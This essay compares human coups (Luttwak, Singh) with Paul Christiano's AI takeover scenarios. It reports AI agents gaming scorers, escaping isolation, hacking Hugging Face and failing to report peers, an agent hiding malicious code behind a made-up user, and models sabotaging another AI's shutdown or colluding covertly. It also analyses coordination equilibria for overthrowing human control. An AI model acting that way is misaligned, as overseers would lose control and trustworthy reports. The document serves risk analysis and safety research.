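# The coup d'état as a model of AI takeover

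## How coups succeed: Luttwak and Singh

In AI safety, the coup d'état is one model of how AI systems might take control from the people they serve. In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared the dynamics of such a takeover to those of "a normal human revolt or coup".

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of a government by people inside the state, usually officers, using part of the state's own machinery. An AI takeover is a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and humans can no longer stop them. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. How well a coup serves as a model of AI takeover depends partly on how human coups work, which scholars have studied and disagree about.

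### What counts as a coup

Older lists of coups mixed them up with most other ways a government can fall. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) merged fourteen such lists. They had to check 1,259 of the entries against news archives and other sources, and could not accept about 810 of those. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by members of the military or another elite inside the state to remove the chief executive.

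A revolution differs from a coup because the masses carry it out. A civil war involves large parts of the population, who need not have any tie to the government, and fighting on a larger scale than in most coups. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup does not require deaths, and most attempts are bloodless, though some have started civil wars. In a foreign conquest, the force comes from outside the country, as when the Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 was a coup because Iranians carried it out, though they probably would not have succeeded without the CIA.

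Powell and Thyne call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They admit the rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles awkward cases such as the Soviet attempt of 1991, which counts as a failure because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

By this measure, about half of all attempts succeed. The working paper *coups and regimes*, which uses a later version of the same dataset, reports 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950, or 49.9%. The rate varies widely by country, from nine successes in thirteen attempts in Haiti to none in thirteen in Venezuela. The overall figure overstates a plot's chance of success, because Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, so a conspiracy that the secret police break up before it acts is not counted.

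### Luttwak and the machinery of the state

Edward Luttwak wrote his handbook *Coup d'État* (1968, revised 2016) as though he were advising the plotters. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of how rulers protect themselves, credits the book with shaping nearly everyone's thinking on the subject. Luttwak defines a coup as the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to end the government's control of the rest.

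Luttwak's argument starts with bureaucracy. Where officials are the personal servants of a ruler, the only way to seize power is to capture the ruler. In a modern state, officials stay when governments change, and they carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level, behaviour Luttwak describes as machinelike. Whoever captures the offices that issue orders can therefore direct a great many people who never agreed to a coup. Coups are hard in the most advanced countries because officials there have their own idea of which orders are proper.

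Luttwak sets three preconditions for a coup. First, political participation must be limited to a small fraction of the population. In his view, plotters could seize the government in London but would not keep it for long, because the public and the civil service understand the legal basis of government and would act to restore it. Second, the state must be substantially independent. The Hungarian revolutionaries of 1956 quickly controlled the army, the police and the radio, but this did them little good because the old regime had relied on the Soviet army, which could not be seized in Budapest. Third, the state must have a political centre worth taking. Plotters who seized Washington in 1800 would have gained very little, because power still lay with the individual states, but by 1900 they would have gained a good deal.

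Rich countries can become vulnerable to coups too. Luttwak thinks that a severe economic crisis, a lost war or years of unstable coalitions can weaken the public's attachment to its institutions. His example is France in 1958. The army in Algeria seemed close to drastic action, few people cared to defend the Fourth Republic, and Charles de Gaulle returned to office with the power to rule by decree for six months. Constitutional forms survived, but Luttwak still considers the events analogous to a coup.

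Once the country is suitable, the plotters work out who could stop them. Luttwak counts only the forces that could intervene at the scene, usually the capital, in the 12 to 24 hours before the plotters control the machinery of government. Portugal in 1967 had about 150,000 people under arms, but most of them were in Africa or lacked transport or training. That left three or four battalions, perhaps 4,000 soldiers, who could intervene.

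The plotters need a few of these units to act for them and the others to stay where they are. Luttwak recommends simple units for active use, because the defection of a few specialists does little harm to them, and advises recruiting the officers who actually command them. Complex units are better targets for paralysis, and for this he advises recruiting technicians. For example, losing one man in a hundred might be enough to keep a brigade out of the coup if it is 300 kilometres away and has to fly to the capital. Its pilots can stop it, and so can the control-tower staff at either airport or the people who run its link to the government.

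Recruitment is the dangerous part of a coup because any officer the plotters approach may betray them. Early recruits attract later ones, which Luttwak calls a bandwagon effect, but recruits drift back into neutrality or even opposition if the coup does not come. The plotters therefore cannot set a date far ahead and have to act as soon as they have infiltrated enough of the forces.

On the day of the coup, separate teams target the palace, the army headquarters, the communications facilities and the homes of leading politicians. They time their departures to enter the capital simultaneously. The plotters have no headquarters of their own, because one would give the government something to attack. Other soldiers block the roads against units that the plotters could not infiltrate. Luttwak describes a loyal officer who arrives at one of these roadblocks with orders to occupy the parliament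 and the radio station. The orders came from an unusual person through an unusual channel, because the plotters have cut the telephones and arrested the officer's normal superiors, and they sound like the orders of someone staging a coup. The soldiers at the roadblock wear the same uniform and also have orders. The officer naturally asks for clarification but gets none, and the plotters need this delay to last only a few hours.

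After that, the plotters, who have spent weeks destabilising the government, want to prevent further change. They keep their own commanders busy and out of touch with each other so that none tries a second coup. They also hide how few they are. The officers and civil servants outside the plot are indispensable to any government, and would bargain or resist if they realised this. While each of them feels alone and fears for their career, or worse, most will do nothing. Luttwak thinks this passivity is the key to victory, and the plotters can get it without persuading anyone.

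Luttwak's evidence consists mainly of cases, and he draws quite strong conclusions from some of them. South Korea once had separate security organisations for its army, navy and air force. In 1977, under American pressure to coordinate better against North Korean commandos, it merged them into one command. Two years later, after the assassination of President Park Chung Hee, the head of that command, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to take over the country. Luttwak says that this could not have happened with three competing organisations. He may be right, but his book also mentions a South Korean coup in the early 1960s, long before the merger. Having the handbook also doesn't seem to be much of an advantage. After Moroccan air force jets failed to kill King Hassan II in 1972, investigators found a heavily annotated copy on the desk of the dead defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir, whose orders the pilots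 had reportedly followed.

### Singh and the problem of picking a side

About half of coup attempts fail, even though many plotters manage to infiltrate some units and seize some buildings. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) tries to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. Sutton (2016) notes in a review that Singh treats the causes, course and outcomes of coups separately. This is sensible, since a grievance that leads officers to rebel may have no bearing on whether they win.

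Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and a dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. His main example is Ghana, according to Anderson (2016).

The theory comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a coordination game, each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. For example, it hardly matters whether drivers keep to the left or the right, so long as they all do the same. Each convention is an equilibrium, a pattern of choices that no party gains by abandoning on its own.

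On the night of a coup, soldiers can hardly tell whether it has a chance, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* makes this point in its summary of Singh's argument. Each commander therefore tries to guess what the others will do. If they all expect the coup to fail, they stay loyal and it fails, but if they all expect it to succeed, they go along and it succeeds. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the same army, with the same weapons and the same opinion of the president, could end up in either.

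A coup is a coordination game, so a weak and unpopular faction can win if enough soldiers believe that the others are about to give in. Such a win would be strange in a small battle, which the stronger side should win, or in a vote among officers, which the more popular side should win. Singh accordingly finds that success is closely associated with the plotters' ability to project control and make their victory look inevitable.

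That correlation may partly reflect actual strength, since plotters who are winning find it easier to look like winners. Interviews help because participants can say what they believed at the time and why they acted, but they give these accounts already knowing how the coup ended.

### When joining pays

Suppose an officer has to choose between joining a coup and staying loyal to the government. If he joins and the coup succeeds, he gains b, such as a promotion. If he joins and it fails, he suffers a loss of c, which may be prison or a firing squad. If he stays loyal and the coup succeeds, he loses d, because the new rulers will remember that he didn't join them. If he stays loyal and the government survives, his position doesn't change.

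| | The coup wins | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| The officer joins | +b | −c |
| The officer stays loyal | −d | 0 |

Let p be the officer's estimate of the chance of success, and assume that one officer is too minor to change it. On average joining is worth pb − (1 − p)c, and staying loyal is worth −pd. Joining is the better choice when

pb − (1 − p)c > −pd, which rearranges to p > c/(b + c + d).

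The right-hand side is the joining threshold, the chance of success above which a party does better by joining. With b = 2, c = 5 and d = 3, the threshold is 5/10, or 50%.

Now suppose every commander in the capital has these stakes and at midnight puts the coup's chances at 30%. Joining is worth 0.6 − 3.5 = −2.9 and staying loyal is worth −0.9, so everyone stays loyal and the coup fails.

Suppose instead that at one o'clock the plotters take the national radio station and calmly announce that the armed forces have assumed power. The commanders raise their estimate of the coup's chance of success to 60%. Joining is now worth 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 and staying loyal is worth −1.8, so they all join. The announcement was false when the plotters made it, but the commanders made it true by acting on it. Both values are negative, so the commanders would have preferred no coup at all, but they join because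 staying loyal would be worse.

A broadcast works much better than a private telephone call to each commander, because everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it. A commander who suspects a bluff may still join, guessing that the rest will believe it.

Either side can also change the stakes. If the plotters threaten anyone who holds out, raising d from 3 to 8, the threshold drops to 5/15, or 33%. If the government is notorious for shooting failed plotters, so that c is 15 rather than 5, the threshold rises to 15/20, or 75%. The example leaves out the option of waiting until one side has won, which is what most officers do if Luttwak is right.

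### Positions or expectations

Luttwak argues that plotters win mainly through the positions they hold. A general may be certain that the coup will fail, but his certainty makes no difference if his aircraft cannot take off and the road is blocked. Singh argues that holding the airfield and blocking the road matter largely because of what other soldiers conclude from them.

Luttwak's and Singh's accounts are closer than this suggests. Luttwak's plotters conceal their numbers to manage what people believe, and the first broadcast from the captured station also signals recruits throughout the bureaucracy to begin their sabotage. Still, the two accounts would explain the same event differently. In January 1966 a group of young Nigerian officers killed both the federal prime minister and the ruler of the powerful Northern Region, but the army's senior officer, Major-General Aguiyi-Ironsi, took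 power himself with the help of the police and the civil service. Luttwak argues that the young officers failed because they overextended themselves by striking at two centres at once. On Singh's account, the outcome would depend on whom the other officers expected their colleagues to obey that day, and a senior general is a fairly obvious guess.

In the 2016 preface, Luttwak writes that plotters now gain little by seizing the radio station, because even a small country may have a dozen broadcasters and people increasingly get their news through social media. By Singh's logic, plotters still need to make an announcement that every officer hears and that the government cannot immediately contradict, but this is harder now that seizing one station is not enough.

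Luttwak and Singh also disagree about defence, although neither presents it as a disagreement. Luttwak reports that nervous rulers keep several armed forces apart and discourage them from communicating, so strictly that a birthday party with guests from the army and the national guard may end in interrogations. This makes it difficult to assemble a plot. But if a coup is a coordination game, as Singh argues, loyal officers have to coordinate too, and a commander who is forbidden to telephone the other barracks cannot find out whether they are still loyal.

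## Christiano's account of takeover as a coup

Luttwak's plotters spend weeks getting their people into position. In the takeover Paul Christiano described in 2023, AI systems are already in position because people put them there for ordinary commercial and military reasons. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. In 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

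### A world that runs on AI

In his February 2023 talk, Christiano described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. In this scenario, by the time anything goes wrong, AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres. They write most code, make most trades, run most investment firms and handle complicated lawsuits, and they would do the fighting in a war. People who still work in these fields depend on AI to tell them what is going on. Christiano did not say how far off this world was, but he pointed out that if AI's economic impact doubles every year, it soon grows from billions of dollars to trillions. That thousandfold increase would take about ten years.

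As this happens, people stop understanding the fields that AI runs. The systems are fast and numerous, and they have seen far more data about their field than any person has. Christiano gave examples in Patel's October 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*. Businesses run by AI would deal mainly with other businesses run by AI, so a good marketing strategy would be one that works on AI buyers. A person might know how such a market started but have no idea why anything in it now succeeds.

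Christiano conceded, when someone in the audience pressed him, that most people already live like this. He said he had little idea what goes on in an Amazon warehouse. Today someone else does know, but in his scenario there may be nobody who does. He does not think this is bad in itself, but it affects how developers train AI. If they cannot judge a system's decisions, they let it act, measure the results and adjust it towards whatever scored well. Christiano compares this to selecting organisms for fitness without looking at how they make decisions.

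Supervision also passes to AI systems, which watch other AI systems for bad behaviour and even do ordinary police work, because events move too quickly for people to follow. Christiano's optimistic futures also include this stage. In them, good AI keeps bad AI in check, but the AI systems could still take over if they all tried. He thought humanity would probably have been fine if every deep learning system had turned against it in early 2023, but he expected that margin of safety to disappear. After that, human control would depend on what the AI systems were trying to do.

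### Why AI systems would turn on people

Christiano offers two motives for a takeover. One is reward, the score developers use in training to mark a good result. A system trained on many tasks may learn to work out which action will bring the highest score in any new situation. Usually that means doing the job well. But a physical process measures the results and records the score, and a system that controlled this process could give itself any score.

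Christiano describes a range of ways an AI system might cheat. It might flatter the people who rate it, or write code that breaks the tests meant to check it. It might forge logs, or replace the software that engineers use to log in to a server, so that they cannot find out what happened. At the far end, AI systems disempower humanity so that nobody can later lower their score.

The other motive is a goal unrelated to reward. After training, a system may care about something arbitrary, such as its own survival or the number of paper clips in the world. If it understands that it is in training, it has a reason to behave well so that developers don't change it. After deployment that reason is gone, and the system might prefer to control its own hardware. Christiano told Patel that he expected this motive to emerge a little later than reward seeking.

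With either motive, the AI must understand that people would object, and must deceive or resist them. In 2023 Christiano had only weak examples of such behaviour, from OpenAI's GPT-4. By 2026 he had a better one, and Field (2026) reports his description of it in *'Sock puppets'*. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task, then hid the evidence from the software's maintainer and invented a user to argue that the code was reasonable. This looks a lot like reward seeking, although it doesn't show that the agent wanted anything beyond finishing its task.

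Someone at the 2023 talk asked whether the problem would go away if an AI system remained unsure what people wanted and treated their feedback as evidence about it. Christiano was interested in such training methods but replied that they depend on giving the system the right initial beliefs about what people want and the right rule for learning from what they do. He knew of lots of plausible options, but none that seemed great. He described his conclusions as fairly plausible ("tens of percent") rather than very likely.

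### An abrupt failure

Christiano thinks AI systems may not misbehave a little more each year, which would give people time to respond, because small offences are mistakes even from the AI's point of view. When a system wrecks a server, engineers notice and penalise it. The penalty may teach the system to behave, or to misbehave only when nobody will be able to penalise it afterwards, and Christiano does not know which lesson training would instil. A system that had learned the second lesson would look well behaved until a takeover became possible.

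Christiano told Patel that the failure was reasonably likely to be abrupt, even though the loss of understanding before it would be slow and obvious to everyone. Once something plainly bad happens, either people correct the systems or the failures escalate rapidly.

Patel asked how an AI would take over a government. Christiano offered a concrete scenario that he called "in itself very improbable". In this scenario, AI systems control critical infrastructure and run the military, and then something "just like a normal coup" happens. People can no longer fight a war or repel an invasion on their own, so they have no other army to call on. Christiano soon added that this was still his best guess at the median world in which something bad happens. The two remarks are compatible because a detailed scenario can be more typical than the alternatives and still be unlikely to happen exactly as described.

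Most of Christiano's account explains how AI systems come to hold positions from which a coup would be easy. He says almost nothing about the coup itself, such as which systems would move first or how they would deal with the president. His account also requires many systems to turn against humans at about the same time, and he supports this with a separate argument about two equilibria, much like Singh's.

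### Why nobody switches the systems off

Christiano gave Patel two possible reasons why people would not just turn the AI off. The first is that AI systems may be able to prevent it, and he thinks that eventually they will be. The second, which would apply much sooner, is that turning them off will do too much harm. A country that is using a robot army to fight a war cannot shut it down just because something odd has happened, since the enemy's robots will keep coming. In his account, competition also explains why people would deploy systems they could barely control. They would know there was some risk, but others would be developing the same technology, perhaps more recklessly.

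This argument is strongest when the signs of trouble are ambiguous. Once an army has openly turned on its government, keeping it running protects nobody, and the government gives up much less by switching it off. By then the army may be able to stop anyone who tries. The dangerous period comes earlier, when a general has reason to doubt the robots but also has an enemy at the border. Both sides could save themselves by shutting down their robots together, but each would have to trust the other to do it in the middle of a war.

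Patel also asked about a world without killer robots. Christiano replied that holding back creates its own instability. If governments agree to keep AI out of their armies, a system that escapes and copies itself would still be willing to use AI to fight, so it could seize military equipment or direct people to use that equipment. The longer governments hold back while AI improves, the greater the system's advantage over them. In 2023 Christiano said that this scenario represented a tiny fraction of the probability.

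### The 2026 version

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the definition of a takeover he gave on the first evening. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition leaves open how the AI systems came to be in charge, so it would cover a coup, a conquest or a gradual surrender.

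Christiano's account now begins with the automation of AI research. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), he says that full automation could be anywhere from several months to several years away. Better AI would then provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve AI further. If this feedback loop is strong enough to overcome shortages of computing power, algorithms could advance more in six months than they have since the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Christiano believes this would produce superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, and that people would permanently lose control of it without more robust alignment.

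A few days after the lectures, Christiano described a concrete takeover scenario in Patel's second interview, also titled *Paul Christiano* (2026). He spoke as a private citizen. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) summarises the scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In the scenario, a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of superhuman copies take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government.

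Häggström likens the opening to a larger version of an incident earlier in 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lovely (2026) reports in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* that after the hacks on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents at OpenAI took control of an entire cluster of the company's research servers, though this is still a long way from controlling OpenAI.

In the 2026 version, rivals are still the main reason people fail to stop in time, but now they would have to stop research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's view that both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems. If a foreign adversary stole their models or methods, it could race ahead as soon as the American companies paused for safety. Christiano therefore wants both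 companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits few people agree.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports another obstacle from the second lecture. When a government takes drastic action to shut down an AI system, the system can spread confusion about what is happening. A person on the street, in much the same position as Luttwak's loyal officer at the roadblock, cannot tell whether the AI has gone wrong or whether the government or a technology company is abusing it.

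### How the estimates moved

Christiano gave his first widely reported probability estimate in April 2023 on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. David Hoffman reports the estimate in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* as a 10–20% chance that misalignment leads to a catastrophe for the human race. Christiano's later estimates refer to different events, and some apply only if developers do not slow down.

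| Date | Event | Estimate | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Catastrophe from misalignment | 10–20% | No time limit given | Hoffman |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered | Christiano's statement |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within three years | 15% | All things considered | Christiano's statement |
| November 2026 | Takeover within three years | "something like a coin flip" | Development continues as fast as possible | Wells |
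| November 2026 | Takeover within one year | About 10% | Significantly more at full speed | Patel |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | Developers do not slow down | Patel |

In November 2026, Christiano described the one-year risk as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was giving an order of magnitude, so his September estimate of 4% is arguably consistent with it, even though the risk seems to have more than doubled.

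The three-year figures are harder to reconcile. If the risk at full speed is 50%, an overall risk of 15% implies that Christiano thought full speed was at most 30% likely, and that maximum assumes there is no risk if developers slow down. Wells reports him saying that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments sharply slowed development. He had therefore probably become more worried in those two months. He warned in September that his numbers were not stable estimates and did not come from a precise model.

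Christiano's expected date for very powerful AI has moved much further. In 2023, Patel summarised his timelines as a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Three years later, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. According to Constantin, one reason was that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

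Christiano's new timeline probably explains most of the change in his account. In 2023 he had already told Patel that the risks that might arrive especially soon looked different from his median case, with AI not yet in wide use when "something crazy happens quickly". If superintelligence may be a year away, armies and companies have little time to hand control to AI beforehand, and the quick scenario becomes the one to worry about. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise sees little new in the account except the timing, and thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

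### A coup or a conquest

The word "coup" suits the 2023 story quite well, because AI systems that run the army turn on the government they serve, using the state's own machinery. A system that commands troops is doing an officer's job, whatever its legal status, so it arguably counts as the kind of insider Powell and Thyne mean. The systems do not have to infiltrate the army, because the government installed them there.

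Only the opening of the 2026 story resembles a coup. The agents are insiders who turn their employer's computers against it, but the employer is a company, so controlling it gives them servers and software and not authority over soldiers or officials. When they then attack the government, they come from outside the state, as the Tanzanian army did when it drove out Idi Amin. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, that is closer to a foreign conquest than to a coup.

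A takeover by a company's AI agents could still turn into a coup if government departments and the armed forces already relied on them, because the agents would be inside the state before they acted. They might also recruit officers or officials, as the CIA did in Iran in 1953. Christiano told Patel in 2023 that the easiest route to a takeover would almost certainly involve human helpers.

A conquest requires much more of the AI than a coup does. In the 2023 story, the systems might not have to be much cleverer than a competent general staff, because people have already given them the weapons and have no other army. In the 2026 story, they start with a data centre and have to acquire everything else while facing opposition. They could plausibly do this only if superintelligence gave them an overwhelming advantage. Christiano thinks it would, and according to Patel, he believes people might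 have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

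## Would separate AI systems act together?

In a world that runs on AI, one misbehaving system may pose little threat. Near the end of his 2023 talk, Christiano said that other AI systems would oppose it or report it to people, who could correct it. A takeover therefore needs many systems to act together, even though they do different jobs for different owners. His explanation of how this could happen is the part of his account that most resembles a theory of coups.

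### Two equilibria

Suppose AI systems could take over only by acting together. Christiano argued that trying to take over is then reasonable for each system if and only if the others will also try. This gives two equilibria. In one, people are basically in control and every system behaves, because some other AI would crush any system that misbehaved. In the other, people have lost control and nothing deters any system, because each knows that the rest are taking part.

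The same systems could end up in either equilibrium, as the same army could in Singh's theory. A clean record is therefore fairly weak evidence of what a system would do given a good opportunity.

Christiano thinks the first equilibrium is stable when a takeover would be hard, but extremely unstable when AI systems could easily overpower people, because a few defections might show all the others where the Schelling point lies. A Schelling point, or focal point, is a choice that people converge on because it stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Schelling's argument that people often solve coordination problems this way. Two people who have to meet in Paris but have not agreed on a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

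### What could tip the balance

Christiano suggested three things that might move AI systems from good behaviour to a takeover. One is a shock such as a war, which makes it harder for people to notice problems and gives cover for strange behaviour. In Singh's terms, a war would raise every system's estimate of the chance of success, without any plotting. It would also partly serve the same purpose as a radio broadcast in a coup, because every system would know that the others had heard about it.

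A cascade could have the same effect. A few systems might decide that a takeover will probably succeed and start to misbehave. As the world gets stranger, others conclude that people are losing control, and each takes whatever it wants where it operates. Luttwak describes a similar bandwagon in coups, but his recruits join a common plot.

AI systems might also signal to each other that it is time to act. This is the closest counterpart to the plotters' announcement on the captured radio station, and like that announcement, it could be a bluff.

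Copies of one AI system might not need an announcement to coordinate. Human plotters need one because officers cannot know what the others will do, but a copy can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), an experiment with coordination games, distinguishes players who choose the first answer that comes to mind from players who choose the answer most likely to occur to someone else. Two copies in the same situation would tend to match by choosing the first answer that comes to mind, while two strangers who did so would often fail to match.

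Identical copies of an AI could make a takeover more sudden than a coup. In a group of ten officers, one might rebel alone, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. The first rebellion eventually brings in all ten, but the government has some warning because they join one at a time. Ten identical AI copies in identical circumstances have the same threshold for joining, so none rebels before the others. They all hold back until some event pushes them past that threshold together.

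### Correlated failure

Christiano's argument depends on correlated failure, in which many AI systems misbehave at once because they share training, design or circumstances. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose ten AI systems each have a 10% chance of being misaligned.

| How the ten systems are related | At least one is misaligned | All ten are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
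| Their chances are independent | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two unrelated groups of five copies | 19% | 1 in 100 |
| All ten are copies | 10% | 1 in 10 |

In every row, an average of one system is misaligned. Independent systems fail often, but usually only one or two at a time, which warns people and leaves plenty of loyal systems to respond. Copies fail less often, but they all fail together, so no loyal system is left.

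Assuming independence is too optimistic for real AI systems, because developers use similar methods and much of the same data. A takeover also might not need all ten systems. If six were enough, the chance would rise to about one in 6,800, still assuming independence. But ten misaligned systems might each have a different goal, in which case they would not necessarily help each other.

### The Hugging Face incident

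The most detailed evidence on whether AI agents act together comes from the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular security flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

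The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Most did so to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

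At first about 20% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. Then one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. Within hours, participation rose to over 90%. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This looks a lot like Christiano's cascade, but it may not have been a coordination game. An officer who rebels too early may be shot, whereas nobody punished the first agents to attack Hugging Face. The breakthrough also showed that the attack worked, which would have attracted agents that did not care what the others did. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. The AI labelled 97 as showing an interest in the scorer and only 21 as showing a wish to help peers or the group,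 although the investigators did not check these labels closely.

The incident is better evidence that similar systems converge on similar behavior. An agent set up the main message board without knowing that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents introduced personal mailboxes, also about five hours apart, and the investigators believe the second did so independently. Agents often understood messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the agents were instances of the same or similar models doing similar work.

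They still had trouble coordinating. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. After another agent accidentally impersonated a colleague, agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could tell whose instructions were genuine, though at least one apparently trusted a signature without checking it. Luttwak's officer at the roadblock also has to work out whose instructions are genuine.

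About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model and about 5% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident provides little evidence on whether systems from rival companies would cooperate. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their eagerness to do so. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it misled them about its fellow agents.

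A group of agents can also pass its work on to different models. Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that, according to OpenAI's report, agents based on another model found the old board on July 19 and built on what they read there. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations continued the effort and operated undetected for weeks.

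The computer scientist Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes the explanation for the "swarm" as "relatively mundane". That may well be right, but Christiano's argument only requires systems that respond to what they expect other systems to do, and an ordinary program can do that.

Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that such incidents are precursors to an AI takeover by military force. Christiano said in 2023 that local failures could be a great source of evidence if developers did not simply penalise them, because penalties alone might teach systems to wait for a bigger opportunity.

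### What a system stands to lose

An officer knows what he would lose by joining a failed coup, but what an AI system would lose is less obvious. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if it is shut down afterward. For a system with a long-term goal, shutdown is a serious loss, and retraining could be worse because the retrained system might work against that goal.

Loyalty may not protect the system either. An officer who stays loyal to a surviving government keeps his position, but developers may retrain or replace a perfectly obedient AI system. Call this loss e. As before, b is the gain from joining a successful takeover, c the loss from joining a failed one and d the loss from staying loyal when one succeeds. Joining now pays when

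pb − (1 − p)c > −pd − (1 − p)e, which rearranges to p > (c − e)/(b + c + d − e).

With the earlier values of b = 2, c = 5 and d = 3, the joining threshold was 50%. If e is 4, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%. The system is then like an officer who expects to be purged next month and has little reason to wait.

Some of the Hugging Face agents reasoned in this way. Those that had seen an illegitimately obtained answer called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did. Other agents recruited them for experiments that could ruin the poisoned agents' runs but would help the group. One poisoned agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had not set up the check these agents feared, but their belief in it made them willing to take the risk. By contrast,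 the agent that first proposed one type of experiment backed out of its own experiment when it judged the risk to its task too high.

The formula assumes that a system must join the takeover to benefit from it. A system that wants the world to contain more paper clips would get them even if it left the takeover to copies with the same goal. It might therefore stay out and let the others take the risk, but if every copy did this, there would be no takeover. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind, and agents regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Copies might also realise that they are likely to make the same choice, so none could count on the others to act while it stayed out.

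### Would they report each other?

The peaceful equilibrium depends on AI systems stopping or reporting other systems that misbehave. In the Hugging Face transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none of them did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Of those that considered reporting, some decided it was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, and some posted about it on the message board instead. A clear reporting channel might have helped a little, but agents that treat each other as the proper authority would not necessarily use it.

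*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes a more controlled test. Researchers gave eight models tasks that would cause another AI to be shut down if done properly. In one scenario, a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server (Toback, 2026, *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*). The models knew about past interactions with the other AI, but nobody asked them to protect it. All eight protected it at least sometimes, for instance by introducing errors into their work or interfering with the shutdown. The rates reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other AI had been cooperative, but models also protected AIs they recognised as uncooperative.

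Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention peer preservation. The models might have been showing solidarity with other AIs, but in a second Fortune (2026) article the researchers suggest a milder possibility, a general aversion to harming other agents. The motive may not matter much to a developer who relies on AI to supervise AI, because a supervisor that grades other systems leniently out of kindness still makes it safer for them to misbehave. However, these scenarios were invented, and sparing another AI from shutdown is very different from joining it in a takeover.

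The evidence for unprompted collusion is weaker. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents with ordinary instructions a secret channel and compared the results with a control in which all agents communicated in public. The pair gained an advantage in 57.89% of models tested. But any gain above zero counted, and chance alone might put about half the models above zero if the channel made no difference. A separate judge's score rose by at least one point in only 10.53% of models. With prompts to collude, both figures were 78.95%, which shows that many models could collude when asked.

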